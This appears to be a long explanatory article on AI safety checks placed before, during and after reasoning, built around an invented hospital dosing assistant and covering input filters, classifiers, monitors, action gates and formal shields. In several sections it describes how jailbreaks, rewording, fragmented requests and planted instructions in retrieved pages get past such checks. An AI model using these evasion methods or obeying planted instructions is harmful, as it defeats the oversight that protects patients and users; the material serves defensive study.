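# Safety checks before, during and after AI reasoning, and why output monitoring is the common choice

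## What it means to check an AI system before, during or after it reasons

A safety check on an AI system is any mechanism, outside the model's own training, that inspects something and can block, change or record it, or escalate it to a person. Companies that build chatbots usually call this a guardrail, and they use the same word for checks on software agents, which are language models that call other programs and take actions as well as write text. A check can examine what goes into the model, watch the model while it works, or examine what comes out. It can also hold the system to limits written in advance.

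The timing of a check determines what evidence it can use and how much harm it can still prevent. Whether output checking is the usual choice in deployed systems depends on what "after" means. An example makes it easier to distinguish checks before, during and after reasoning.

### One dose, from request to patient

A hypothetical hospital assistant runs on a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. It proposes doses of dorvane, an invented painkiller with a maximum of 1,200 mg a day. One patient takes 300 mg three times a day, 900 mg in all, and is still in pain. Her doctor types a request to increase the dose from tomorrow morning.

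The assistant's software fetches her chart, her latest kidney results and the hospital's guideline page on dorvane, and passes them to the model along with the doctor's words. The model then writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call its chain of thought: pain uncontrolled, kidneys normal, add 200 mg to each dose. It uses these steps to produce a sentence for the doctor and a proposed order, which is a tool call (a structured request to another program). The order is for 500 mg three times a day, or 1,500 mg a day, which is 300 mg over the ceiling.

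If nothing stops the order, the ordering software accepts it, the pharmacy dispenses the tablets and a nurse gives them. Two doses bring the patient to 1,000 mg, and the third, in the evening, puts her over the limit. The hospital could put a check at any point in this process.

| Point in the path | What a check there could catch | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor's prompt | A request that names the wrong patient | Input check |
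| Chart, kidney results, guideline page | An outdated result, or a page that someone has altered to show a higher ceiling | Input check |
| The model's reasoning | A step that adds 200 mg per dose without totalling the day | Parallel monitor |
| The sentence for the doctor | A false statement about the safe maximum | Output check |
| The proposed order | Three doses of 500 mg exceed 1,200 mg | Output check (action gate) |
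| Dispensing and giving | A running total about to pass 1,200 mg | Parallel monitor |
| The records, a week later | An order that should never have gone through | Retrospective audit |

### The four placements

An input check inspects what reaches the model before the model reasons about it, including the typed prompt, retrieved documents, sensor readings and results from other programs. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, the documentation for a software library of guardrails, describes five types. Input rails screen the user's message, retrieval rails screen fetched documents, dialog rails steer a conversation over several turns, and output rails screen the model's responses. Execution rails cover both the arguments of a tool call and the results that come back, so they act as an output check on the arguments and an input check on the results.

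An operating envelope is an explicit, machine-checkable statement of the states a system may be in and the actions it may take, such as "No more than 1,200 mg of dorvane in any 24 hours." It must cover states as well as actions because two orders of 700 mg could each pass a limit on single orders but together come to 1,400 mg. Only a rule about the running total would stop the second order. An envelope does not protect against hazards its writers left out. A dose of 1,200 mg is within the limit but may still harm a patient whose kidneys clear the drug slowly. A shield, which engineers compute from a formal specification, is stricter than a plain limit because it allows only actions from which the system can continue safely.

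A parallel monitor is a separate process that watches the system while it reasons, generates or acts, and can interrupt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, lists a model's internal computations and its chain of thought among the points where operators can monitor a system and intervene. In the dosing case, such a monitor could flag the extra 200 mg as soon as it appeared in the reasoning, before any order existed. Other monitors track a system's behaviour. In the Simplex design from control engineering, for example, a simple trusted controller takes over when a complex one strays from safe behaviour.

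An output check inspects a finished answer before anyone receives it, or a proposed action before any program carries it out. A check on actions is more precisely called an "action gate". The gate on the dorvane order needs only a multiplication and a comparison. Checking the sentence for the doctor requires judging language, which is harder and goes wrong in less predictable ways.

### What a check can do when it finds something

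Suppose the gate has caught the order for 1,500 mg. It could block the order, or modify it by cutting each dose to 400 mg, which is permitted but was not chosen by a clinician. It could return the order to the model for revision, escalate to a pharmacist, switch to a backup (here, the patient's existing 900 mg), or let the order through and only record it. *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer list of thirteen guardrail actions, drawn from 32 studies, and matches them to the points where each might apply. In its illustrative mapping, designers can block, filter or modify a final result, but can only flag an intermediate result, evaluate it or have a human intervene.

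Real designs combine these responses. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents and of guardrails for them, the guardrail passes each tool call, blocks it or returns corrective feedback. Once the agent has used up its retries, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the full history. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a system for groups of agents, can allow an action, give the agent feedback without stopping it, pause for the user's approval, or block the action. When checks disagree about an event, the most restrictive verdict applies. Some designs set the response by type of action. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), a governance framework for agents, sends any recommended change to a patient's treatment plan to a clinician for approval, so the dorvane order would go to a clinician even at a lawful dose.

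A hospital system that uses no language model shows how much the response to a flagged problem matters. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 123,914 prescriptions that rule-based software flagged during 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. When the software only showed the doctor a reminder, 0.99% of flagged prescriptions were stopped, which is close to the effect of a check that only records problems. When it required a revision or a written reason, 54.2% were stopped, and when it required a revision without exception, 96.91% were. The hospital did not assign these levels at random, so the flagged errors probably differ from level to level, and the differences in these rates don't cleanly measure the effect of each response.

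Escalation at the same hospital also had a weakness, because the software issued a prescription if the doctor gave a reason for keeping it and the pharmacist on duty did not answer within 30 seconds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes the general point that monitoring mainly supports detection and escalation, and that its effectiveness depends on whether its signals trigger an appropriate intervention in time.

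### Misses and false alarms

Any check that sorts harmful cases from harmless ones can miss a harmful case or stop a harmless one. Suppose the assistant proposes 1,000 dorvane orders in a month, 20 of which would harm the patient. The gate stops 16 of those 20 and lets the other 4 through. It also stops 49 of the 980 harmless orders.

- Miss rate: the share of harmful cases that the check lets through, or P(pass | harmful). Here it is 4/20, or 20%.
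- False-alarm rate: the share of harmless cases that the check blocks or flags, or P(stop | harmless). Here it is 49/980, or 5%.

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) define the two errors by the same conditional probabilities and argue that reducing one tends to increase the other or make the system less useful. A stricter gate might catch 19 of the 20 harmful orders but also stop 147 of the harmless ones, lowering the miss rate to 5% and raising the false-alarm rate to 15%.

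A pharmacist receiving the alerts would find most of them unjustified, which neither error rate shows. The original gate produces 65 alerts, of which 16 are justified, about one in four. The stricter gate produces 166, of which 19 are justified, about one in nine. The justified share falls as harm gets rarer, even if both error rates stay the same. False alarms can lead to missed harm, because people stop reading alerts that are usually wrong. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a study of hospital records, notes that clinicians can override more than 90% of medication alerts, and that habitual overriding leads them to overlook the true ones.

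The Shanghai percentages are shares of *flagged* prescriptions, so they don't measure what share of dangerous prescriptions the rules missed. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into producing what its safety training should prevent), makes a related distinction. It reports how often an attack gets past the guardrail separately from how often it succeeds against the whole system. An attack can get past an input check and still fail because the model refuses.

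A gate that stopped every order would have a miss rate of zero but would leave the patient in pain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of agent safety, therefore uses the safe success rate as its main measure of enforcement. This is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule.

### Three meanings of "after"

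A check can come after the model's reasoning but before anyone sees the answer. In the dosing case, software reads the sentence written for the doctor and withholds it if it misstates the maximum. A check can also come after the reasoning but before an action takes effect, such as when the gate holds the order. A retrospective audit, such as a pharmacist's review of last week's records, comes after the effect. It is the only one of these checks that comes too late to stop an error from taking effect, but it can still lead to treatment for the patient, a corrected rule, or the withdrawal of the assistant.

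Doctronic, an AI service in Utah, is designed to move physician review from before prescription renewals go out to afterwards. It has renewed some prescriptions since January 2026, and the state's medical board wants the pilot stopped, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before any renewal goes out and the next 1,000 afterwards. The system then works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it. Physicians can stop a wrong renewal they find among the first 250, but they may not find one among the next 1,000 until the patient has begun taking the drug.

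The line is harder to draw with agents because one task contains many actions, so describing a check as "after the effect" requires saying which effect. A gate on the dorvane order comes after the reasoning about that order, but possibly while the agent still has letters to write and tests to book. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a safety framework for agents, runs its guardrail once, just before the agent's final reply, because checks after every tool call would add up to a noticeable delay. The guardrail judges the reply together with the tool calls that led to it. In the hospital, it would check the message to the doctor before release, but if the agent had already placed the order through an earlier tool call, it would be auditing the order. Even then, a quick alarm could keep the patient from taking the third tablet.

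### How authors use "post-hoc"

Researchers do not share one set of terms for these checks, mainly because they define "before", "during" and "after" relative to different events. Wang, Ji and colleagues define them relative to the model's text generation. Pre-processing guardrails act on the prompt, intra-processing guardrails on the model's internal features during generation, and post-processing guardrails on the generated output. Under this scheme, any check on a finished answer is "post", even if it blocks the answer before it reaches a reader.

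Dantas and colleagues place their checks before, during or after execution. Pre-execution verification examines a complete plan before the agent carries out any of it. Runtime verification examines each action just before it happens, or a few steps ahead, and cannot cover actions the model has not generated yet. Post-hoc verification analyses the complete trace after the task ends and, as they point out, cannot prevent harm during execution.

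A gate that inspects the dorvane order is a runtime check for Dantas and colleagues, but post-processing by the logic of the jailbreak survey, because the model has finished writing. If the assistant drafted a whole week's schedule and software vetted it before the first tablet, the check would be "pre" for Dantas and colleagues and "post" for the survey. The categories can also be unclear within a single scheme. Dantas and colleagues classify Self-Refine, in which an LLM repeatedly criticises and improves its own work, as post-hoc, which does not fit well with their definition of post-hoc checks as those made after the task ends.

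Authors often use "post-hoc" for the approach they want to improve on. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for output filtering, which the paper contrasts with its own proposal to restrict an agent's choices before the agent emits an action. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for authorising agents' actions, uses the similar label "post-fact" only for tools that log effects once execution has begun or finished. A count of "post-hoc" checks will be much larger if it includes every filter and gate than if it includes only audits. The umbrella term "post-hoc output monitoring" covers both output checks and retrospective audits, so any claim about it has to specify which it concerns.

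### When people write a rule and when software applies it

The 1,200 mg ceiling was set before the doctor typed anything, but software usually checks an operating envelope like this only once there is an order to compare with it. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for such rules. Each rule names a triggering event, a condition to test and a response. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. A dorvane rule would run when an order is proposed and stop it if the 24-hour total exceeded 1,200 mg. The pharmacists might write the rule in March, but it would act between an order's proposal and its execution. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues class AgentSpec as runtime enforcement and treat writing specifications as a separate stage.

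The same ceiling could be enforced at other points. Under the proposal from Cao and colleagues, the agent's options would never include an order above the limit. A dispensing cabinet could block the third dose, and an auditor could search last month's records for totals over 1,200 mg.

The Shanghai hospital's experience shows that a check's results can depend heavily on how its rule is written. In April 2024, the hospital's pharmacists revised the dosage rule for a steroid nasal spray in children aged 3 to 11. Before the change, the software had flagged between two and four prescriptions a month for a wrong dose of that spray. In May, it flagged 3,022 while checking at the same point in the workflow.

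## Checks on the input

The simplest input checks on a language model compare text with written rules, as the Shanghai hospital's software did with prescriptions. More elaborate checks measure how predictable the text is, classify it with a trained model, or use a second language model to work out what the user wants. These generally catch more attacks but tend to be slower and to cost more to run.

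### Pattern rules

A pattern rule checks whether text matches a set pattern. It can search for a banned phrase, or find phone numbers and email addresses by their format so that software can remove them before the text goes to an outside company's model. In the dosing assistant, one rule could compare the patient number in the doctor's request with the number on the open chart, and another could reject kidney results more than a week old.

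Pattern rules need almost no computing time, and anyone who reads a rule can see why it stopped a request. But they fail on attacks that don't fit a known pattern, as Wang and colleagues note in their survey of jailbreak guardrails. Rewording a request is often enough to get past them.

### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers were studying attacks in which software searched automatically for strings of characters that made a model comply with a forbidden request. The strings were usually gibberish, and Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that relied on this. The filter runs the prompt through a language model and measures how poorly the model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. The prompt passes if

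−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) < T

Here n is the number of tokens, p is the probability the model assigns to token xᵢ given the preceding tokens, and T is the threshold. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the prompt's perplexity.

If the model gives every token in an ordinary sentence a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. Gibberish tokens might get 1 in 10,000. A prompt with 80 ordinary tokens and 20 gibberish ones then has a perplexity of only about 40, because the ordinary tokens bring down the average. Jain and colleagues therefore also checked the prompt in windows of ten tokens, since a window entirely within the gibberish has a perplexity of 10,000.

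Perplexity depends on how predictable the wording is, so a fluent request for something harmful passes. Jain and colleagues set the threshold T at the highest perplexity in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed by design. The filter caught nearly all the prompts with machine-made strings, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it scored the text in windows. The researchers considered it untenable to lose that many harmless requests. Wang and colleagues later set a threshold in the same way, and their filter did worse, letting through 62% of the garbled prompts and every prompt from eight other kinds of attack.

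The filter requires one pass of a language model over the prompt. A false alarm does less damage if the software edits the prompt instead of rejecting it. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025) describes a check that uses a second model to find a suspicious ending and removes it before the prompt reaches the main model.

### Trained prompt classifiers

A prompt classifier learns from examples of harmful and harmless prompts to assign a label or a score to the whole input. Early classifiers missed many harmful prompts. Wang and colleagues tested Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, on prompts alone and found that it let through 70% of jailbreak attempts.

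*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains a more recent kind of input classifier. The researchers write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and restricted subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but acquiring restricted chemicals is not. A language model without safety training then writes requests on all these subjects. Software creates variations of these requests by translating them, paraphrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and a language model invents further attacks. The researchers then add harmless requests and train a language model on the whole collection to recognise harmful inputs. To cover a new danger, they revise the constitution and retrain the classifier.

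Anthropic invited people to attack an early version of its system. On a sample of their prompts, adding the input classifier cut the share of successful attacks from about 14% to 2%. That version, which also had an output classifier, refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so some of its strength probably came from refusing so many requests. A later version, also with both classifiers, raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points.

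Small classifiers are fast. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) converts each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then applies a simple statistical classifier. The two fastest versions take about 38 milliseconds and miss roughly 5% of harmful prompts. With one of these classifiers, a complete request took 53 milliseconds on average, but the slowest 1% took more than 325. Classifiers with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take 50 to 90 milliseconds on one graphics card, according to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026).

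Developers can also combine classifiers of different sizes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a family of openly available input classifiers, includes a model with 0.8 billion parameters for screening every request and a slower one with 4 billion that catches more requests that are ambiguous or disguised. Both return a short label that identifies the policy at issue.

A small trained model can be much cheaper to use than a large general one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) estimates $7 to $11 per million requests for small trained models and $463 to $2,702 for prompting large commercial ones. Those figures come from sorting texts by topic, so they are only a rough guide to the cost of safety checks.

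### Models that infer intent

Some prompts have a harmful purpose but no harmful wording. An intent check uses a language model to identify what the user is trying to obtain and then judge that aim. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of one such system, SelfDefend, one that looks for harmful passages and one that first summarises the user's intention. Against an attack that breaks a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, the first version let through 59% of prompts and the second 13%. Summarising the intention helped much less against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, where the second version let through 77% in one test and 97% in another.

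The table gives averages across nine kinds of attack on Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The attacks let through include those that Llama 3 then refused.

| Input check | Method | Attacks let through | Added delay on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Predictability of the wording | 96% | Negligible |
| Llama Guard | Trained classifier | 70% | Negligible |
| Prompt Guard | Small trained classifier | 60% | Negligible |
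| SelfDefend, passages | Language model looks for harmful passages | 43% | Negligible |
| SelfDefend, intent | Language model summarises the aim first | 36% | Negligible |
| WildGuard | Trained classifier | 35% | Generally under half a second |
| GuardReasoner | Language model writes out its reasoning first | 28% | Among the longest |

SelfDefend adds little delay because it runs while the main model is processing the request. GuardReasoner used the most memory. Newer designs reason faster. *RealGuard* (2026), for example, reasons in the model's internal states instead of in written text. It makes a routine decision in 57 milliseconds, compared with 792 for a GuardReasoner model of the same size, and classifies requests slightly more accurately.

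Another approach is to give the checking model written rules. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes gpt-oss-safeguard, which takes a policy and a text and reasons about how to label the text, so an operator can change the rules without retraining the model. In OpenAI's hardest test, which required the right label under several policies at once, the larger version succeeded on 46.3% of texts. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better, and that the model is slow and expensive to run on everything. For its own internal version, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content the reasoning model checks, and sometimes runs that model in the background so that users don't have to wait.

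A single message may also contain too little evidence for any of these methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes test conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent is typically unclear from any one message but can be clear from the whole conversation. OpenAI has added a safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations.

### Retrieved documents and tool results

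The dosing assistant also reads the chart, the kidney results and the guideline page, and anyone who can edit those sources could plant an instruction for the model in them. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. A detector scores how likely the fetched text is to contain such an instruction. If the score is high, the software can discard the page and continue with the doctor's request.

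Planted instructions are hard to recognise by their wording, because harmless documents are full of instructions too. A genuine guideline on dorvane might include "halve the dose in kidney disease" and "stop if breathing slows". Google tried perplexity screening on retrieved emails, and *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) concludes that it can be expected to work only on attacks that people cannot read. Code, web addresses and mathematics are also hard to predict, so they can set off false alarms. The method does at least need little extra computation, since the model computes the necessary probabilities anyway.

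Trained detectors can fail because of how operators use their scores. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) warns that a detector may rank attacks correctly on average and still score many of them below a strict threshold. Suppose harmless pages score about 0.2 and pages with planted instructions score about 0.7. The detector separates them perfectly, but an operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 to avoid false alarms will miss every attack.

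False facts are a separate problem. If someone changes the ceiling on the guideline page from 1,200 mg to 2,000 mg, the page contains no planted instruction and reads normally. Software could catch the change without judging the text, by comparing the page with a copy that the hospital's pharmacists had approved.

Commercial systems screen material the user didn't type. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on its Fable models cover everything the model reads, including files, web search results and content from connected services. Those classifiers mainly target restricted subjects such as offensive hacking. Developers also train models to resist planted instructions. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections.

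### Sensor data

Much of the input in a vehicle or an aircraft is numerical, and the simplest check compares each reading with a plausible range. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, give range checking as an example of what a simple aircraft monitor can do, but caution that it may not be enough to protect a neural network. A network can perform badly in some parts of its operating domain even when every reading is within range.

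Out-of-distribution detection addresses part of this problem by measuring how far an input lies from the data on which engineers trained the system. One common measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The vector x holds the current readings, and μ holds their averages in the training data. The matrix Σ records how much each reading varies and how the readings vary together. The check raises an alarm when D² exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that, for example, D² falls below it for 99% of ordinary inputs.

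For example, in a drone's training data for level flight, airspeed might average 15 metres per second with a standard deviation of 2, and motor power 400 watts with a standard deviation of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 between them. For two bell-shaped measurements, the 99% threshold for D² is about 9.2. A reading of 18 metres per second at 460 watts gives a D² of 2.5 and passes. A reading of 12 metres per second at 460 watts gives 22.5 and raises an alarm. The two speeds are equally far from the average, and a range check might accept both readings, but high power with low speed is unusual and could mean that ice has formed on the wings or that a sensor has failed.

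For camera images, engineers usually compute the distance on features from inside the network, because raw pixels vary too much. The check therefore can't finish until at least part of the network has run. Distance also measures only how unfamiliar an input is, not whether it falls within the written limits of the operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed the system for. A first snowfall may look very unfamiliar but be easy to drive through, and the network may still misread an ordinary street.

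### When the harm depends on the answer

All of these checks would pass the doctor's request to increase the dorvane dose. The patient number matches, the wording is ordinary, the doctor means well and the documents are genuine. The model introduces the dose of 500 mg three times a day by mistake after these checks have run, so they can't catch it.

In the earlier example, 20 of the month's 1,000 orders were harmful. If the input check can't tell which requests will lead to harmful orders, the hospital can only pass every request or stop every request. To identify them, the check would have to work out the correct dose itself or predict the model's errors. It could still sort requests by risk. A patient who already takes 900 mg a day is close to the ceiling, so a rule could send all requests for such patients to a pharmacist.

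An alarming request can also have a harmless answer. A doctor might ask how much dorvane would kill an adult because a patient has just swallowed a bottle of it, and blocking the question could delay treatment. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports that a detector not trained for the task wrongly flagged 85 of 238 (36%) legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained high-risk keywords.

Better classifiers make this error less often. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* compares several at thresholds that flag 1% of harmless requests. ShieldGemma, Google's classifier, caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests when the harmless ones were everyday instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless ones sounded dangerous. WildGuard caught at least 97.5% in both cases. Training can therefore teach a classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones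 that sound dangerous, but it cannot supply facts missing from the request, such as whether the person asking about a fatal dose is really a doctor.

Where the possible harm is extreme, a developer may choose to accept many false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August 2026, Anthropic retrained its classifier with new rules that allow more harmless uses, which cut these diversions by about 85% in its tests. Toxicology requests that Anthropic considers open to misuse still go to the weaker model.

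Attackers can exploit checks that assess a request separately from its answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that people could scatter fragments of a harmful request through innocent-looking material and have the model reassemble them. Such attacks often became detectable only after the model had started to respond, so the researchers replaced Anthropic's separate input classifier with an "exchange classifier", which assesses the prompt first, then the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer.

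People trying to break the new system found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the earlier pair of input and output classifiers. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four, so this is only weak evidence of an improvement. The exchange classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

### What stopping a request early gains

An input check can stop a request before the model generates anything. In Wang and colleagues' tests on attacks, most input checks added negligible delay, and some shortened the average response time because the main model never had to answer the prompts they blocked. Anthropic charges nothing when a classifier blocks a hacking request to a Fable model before any output, but if the classifier stops the model partway through an answer, the customer pays for the input and the text produced so far.

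An input check saves computation overall only if it blocks enough traffic. A check that uses 1% as much computation as an average answer must prevent more than 1% of answers. The later system from Sharma and colleagues increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that that system's successor adds about 1% and refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. On ordinary traffic, safety classifiers like these therefore use more computation than they save, though an input check that uses little computation could save some during a flood of attacks.

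The stronger argument for input checks is that they can keep untrusted text away from the model. Once the altered guideline page reaches the dosing assistant, it can affect the sentence for the doctor, the proposed order and any later tool calls, and the hospital would need to check each of them. If software discards the page when it arrives, the false ceiling cannot affect any of them.

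## Formal limits on what the system may do

A limit written in advance can stop the dosing assistant's overdose, which the input checks missed, because the software only has to compare the proposed order with a number. This check doesn't depend on what the doctor typed or how the model arrived at 500 mg. It is hard to write limits that software can test and that also rule out the harm they are meant to prevent.

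### How engineers write an operating envelope

Developers of self-driving vehicles begin with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is permitted to drive. For a hypothetical delivery van, these might be divided roads, in daylight, without fog, at up to 60 km/h. Each condition has to be translated into something the van can measure. "Without fog" could become "visibility of at least 200 metres" if the van has a sensor that estimates visibility. If fog comes down during a trip, the van has left its domain and has to respond, for instance by slowing down and pulling over.

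Other rules depend on the conditions around the vehicle. Wang and colleagues use AgentSpec, the rule language for agents described earlier, to enforce traffic laws, including one that forbids a car to exceed 30 km/h in fog or rain.

Limits in power and process control are mostly inequalities. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, defines the safe states of a power network by conditions that include

|fₖ| ≤ Fₖ for every line k

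Lⱼ ≤ gⱼ ≤ Uⱼ for every generator j

Here fₖ is the power flowing along line k and Fₖ is the most that line can carry. Each generator's output gⱼ must stay between a minimum Lⱼ and a maximum Uⱼ. The network must also stay connected, and a command may cut off only a limited amount of customer demand. A chemical plant's limits on temperature and pressure take the same form.

Many rules for software agents concern the order of actions. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "until" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Dantas and colleagues give the example that an agent must authenticate before it gets access to data. One way to write this is

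¬read W authenticate

The sign ¬ means "not". The operator W, called "weak until", requires the left-hand side to hold until the right-hand side happens, or forever if it never happens. The formula therefore means that the agent does not read data until it has authenticated, and never reads data if it never authenticates.

The stronger operator U also requires the right-hand condition to become true eventually, so under ¬read U authenticate, an agent would break the rule by answering a general question without ever logging in. Both versions stop applying after the first login. An agent that logs in, logs out and then reads a patient's chart satisfies either formula, though whoever wrote the English sentence probably meant to forbid that.

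### From a rule to an enforcer

To enforce the authentication rule, software only has to track whether the agent has authenticated. It starts in a "not yet" state, where it blocks every attempt to read data but allows other actions. A successful login moves it to an "authenticated" state, where it blocks nothing. Standard algorithms can build a small state machine like this from a temporal-logic formula.

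The dorvane ceiling requires a number in memory. For each patient, the enforcer keeps the total c given in the past 24 hours and allows a new dose d only if

c + d ≤ 1,200 mg

Suppose the patient has had 900 mg and the assistant proposes another 400 mg. The total would be 1,300 mg, so the enforcer blocks the order and c stays at 900. If the assistant then proposes 300 mg, the total would be exactly 1,200 mg. The enforcer allows that dose, raises c to 1,200 and blocks any further dose until one of the earlier ones is more than 24 hours old.

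A counter that resets at midnight would be simpler to program, but it would enforce a different rule. It would allow 1,200 mg at 11 p.m. and another 1,200 mg at 1 a.m., a total of 2,400 mg in two hours.

An enforcer can also act while the model is writing a tool call. Agent-C, one of the systems that Dantas and colleagues review, translates rules about sequences of actions into logic. As the model generates each token, a solver excludes continuations that would break those rules. In Agent-C's evaluation, GPT-5's conformance to the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%. Its task-completion score also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%, because the model produced a permitted call where a simple gate would only have blocked the forbidden one.

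### Computing a shield

Refusing a dose leaves the patient's total unchanged, so an enforcer that checks one order at a time can always keep it under the ceiling. Physical systems, however, often keep moving while software computes a decision. A robot speeding towards a staircase may be unable to stop even though it hasn't broken a rule yet. To build a shield, engineers therefore work out in advance which states still allow the system to stay safe.

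Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, describe the calculation as a game. The system chooses an action, the environment determines which of the possible results follows, and the system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A hypothetical delivery robot in a corridor that ends in stairs has five states:

| State | Action | What can follow |
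|---|---|---|
| Stopped | Wait | Stopped |
| Stopped | Roll forward | Slow |
| Slow | Stop | Stopped |
| Slow | Speed up | Fast |
| Fast | Brake | Stopped on a dry floor, Edge on a wet one |
| Fast | Hold speed | Edge |
| Edge | Brake | Stairs |
| Edge | Turn | Stairs |

The calculation works backwards from the accident:

1. Mark Stairs, the unsafe state.
2. Find any state in which every action could lead to a marked state. At the Edge, braking and turning both end on the stairs, so mark Edge.
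3. Search again. From Fast, holding speed leads to Edge, and so does braking if the floor is wet. The robot can't choose the floor, so mark Fast.
4. Search once more. From Slow the robot can stop, and from Stopped it can wait. Neither state needs a mark, and the search ends.
5. In the unmarked states, forbid every action that could lead to a marked one. The only such action is speeding up from Slow.

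In symbols, W₀ contains every state that is not itself unsafe, and each round keeps only the states with a dependable way to remain in the set:

Wᵢ₊₁ = {s ∈ Wᵢ : some action in s leads only to states in Wᵢ}

For the robot, W₀ is {Stopped, Slow, Fast, Edge}, W₁ is {Stopped, Slow, Fast} and W₂ is {Stopped, Slow}. W₃ equals W₂, so the calculation is complete.

A simple rule against driving onto the stairs would first apply at the Edge, where the robot has no safe action left. The shield intervenes two states earlier. It is also as permissive as possible, since it forbids only actions after which nobody could guarantee safety. Könighofer and colleagues distinguish a pre-shield, which removes the forbidden actions before the system chooses, from a post-shield, which replaces a forbidden choice with a safe one.

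The guarantee depends on the table being accurate. If the engineers had forgotten about wet floors, the table would show braking from Fast as always leading to Stopped. Fast would then stay unmarked, and the shield would let the robot speed up.

The other limitation is that a shield computed in advance has to cover every state the system can reach, which takes too much time and storage for large systems. Könighofer and colleagues describe an alternative that analyses only the next few steps while the system runs, but it can't guarantee an answer by a deadline. When chance makes it impossible to guarantee safety, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. Researchers have used such shields on Atari video games, with 43 safety rules for 31 games. When quantities such as position and speed vary continuously, no algorithm can find the most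 permissive enforcer in every case. Engineers then use stricter limits that they can compute, which also block some safe actions.

### What a gate can enforce

A gate can prevent a violation only if it can detect the action that would cause it. Computer scientists call a rule a safety property if every violation can be identified from a finite stretch of behaviour and nothing that happens later can undo it. The dorvane ceiling is a safety property because a violation is visible in the patient's record as soon as a dose takes the total past 1,200 mg. The rule "every patient in pain eventually gets relief" is not a safety property, because relief could still come however long a patient has waited, so no finite record can show a violation.

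The computer scientist Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule can enforce only safety properties.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends this analysis to agents whose tool calls are irreversible, such as sending an email or moving money. An effective gate, in Ray's definition, never lets a violation through and never interferes with a sequence of actions that obeys the rule. Ray's first theorem states that such a gate exists if and only if the rule meets two conditions. It must be a safety property, and the gate must be able to tell, from its memory and the facts supplied to it, whether the actions so far are still acceptable. (The theorem leaves aside rules that no behaviour could satisfy.)

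The dorvane rule meets both conditions if the gate keeps a total for each patient and has a reliable clock. Ray gives a nearly identical example, a daily cap on what an agent may transfer to any one recipient. The theorem assumes that the supplied facts are correct. Payment totals can be calculated exactly, but software that judges whether an email contains personal information will sometimes be wrong.

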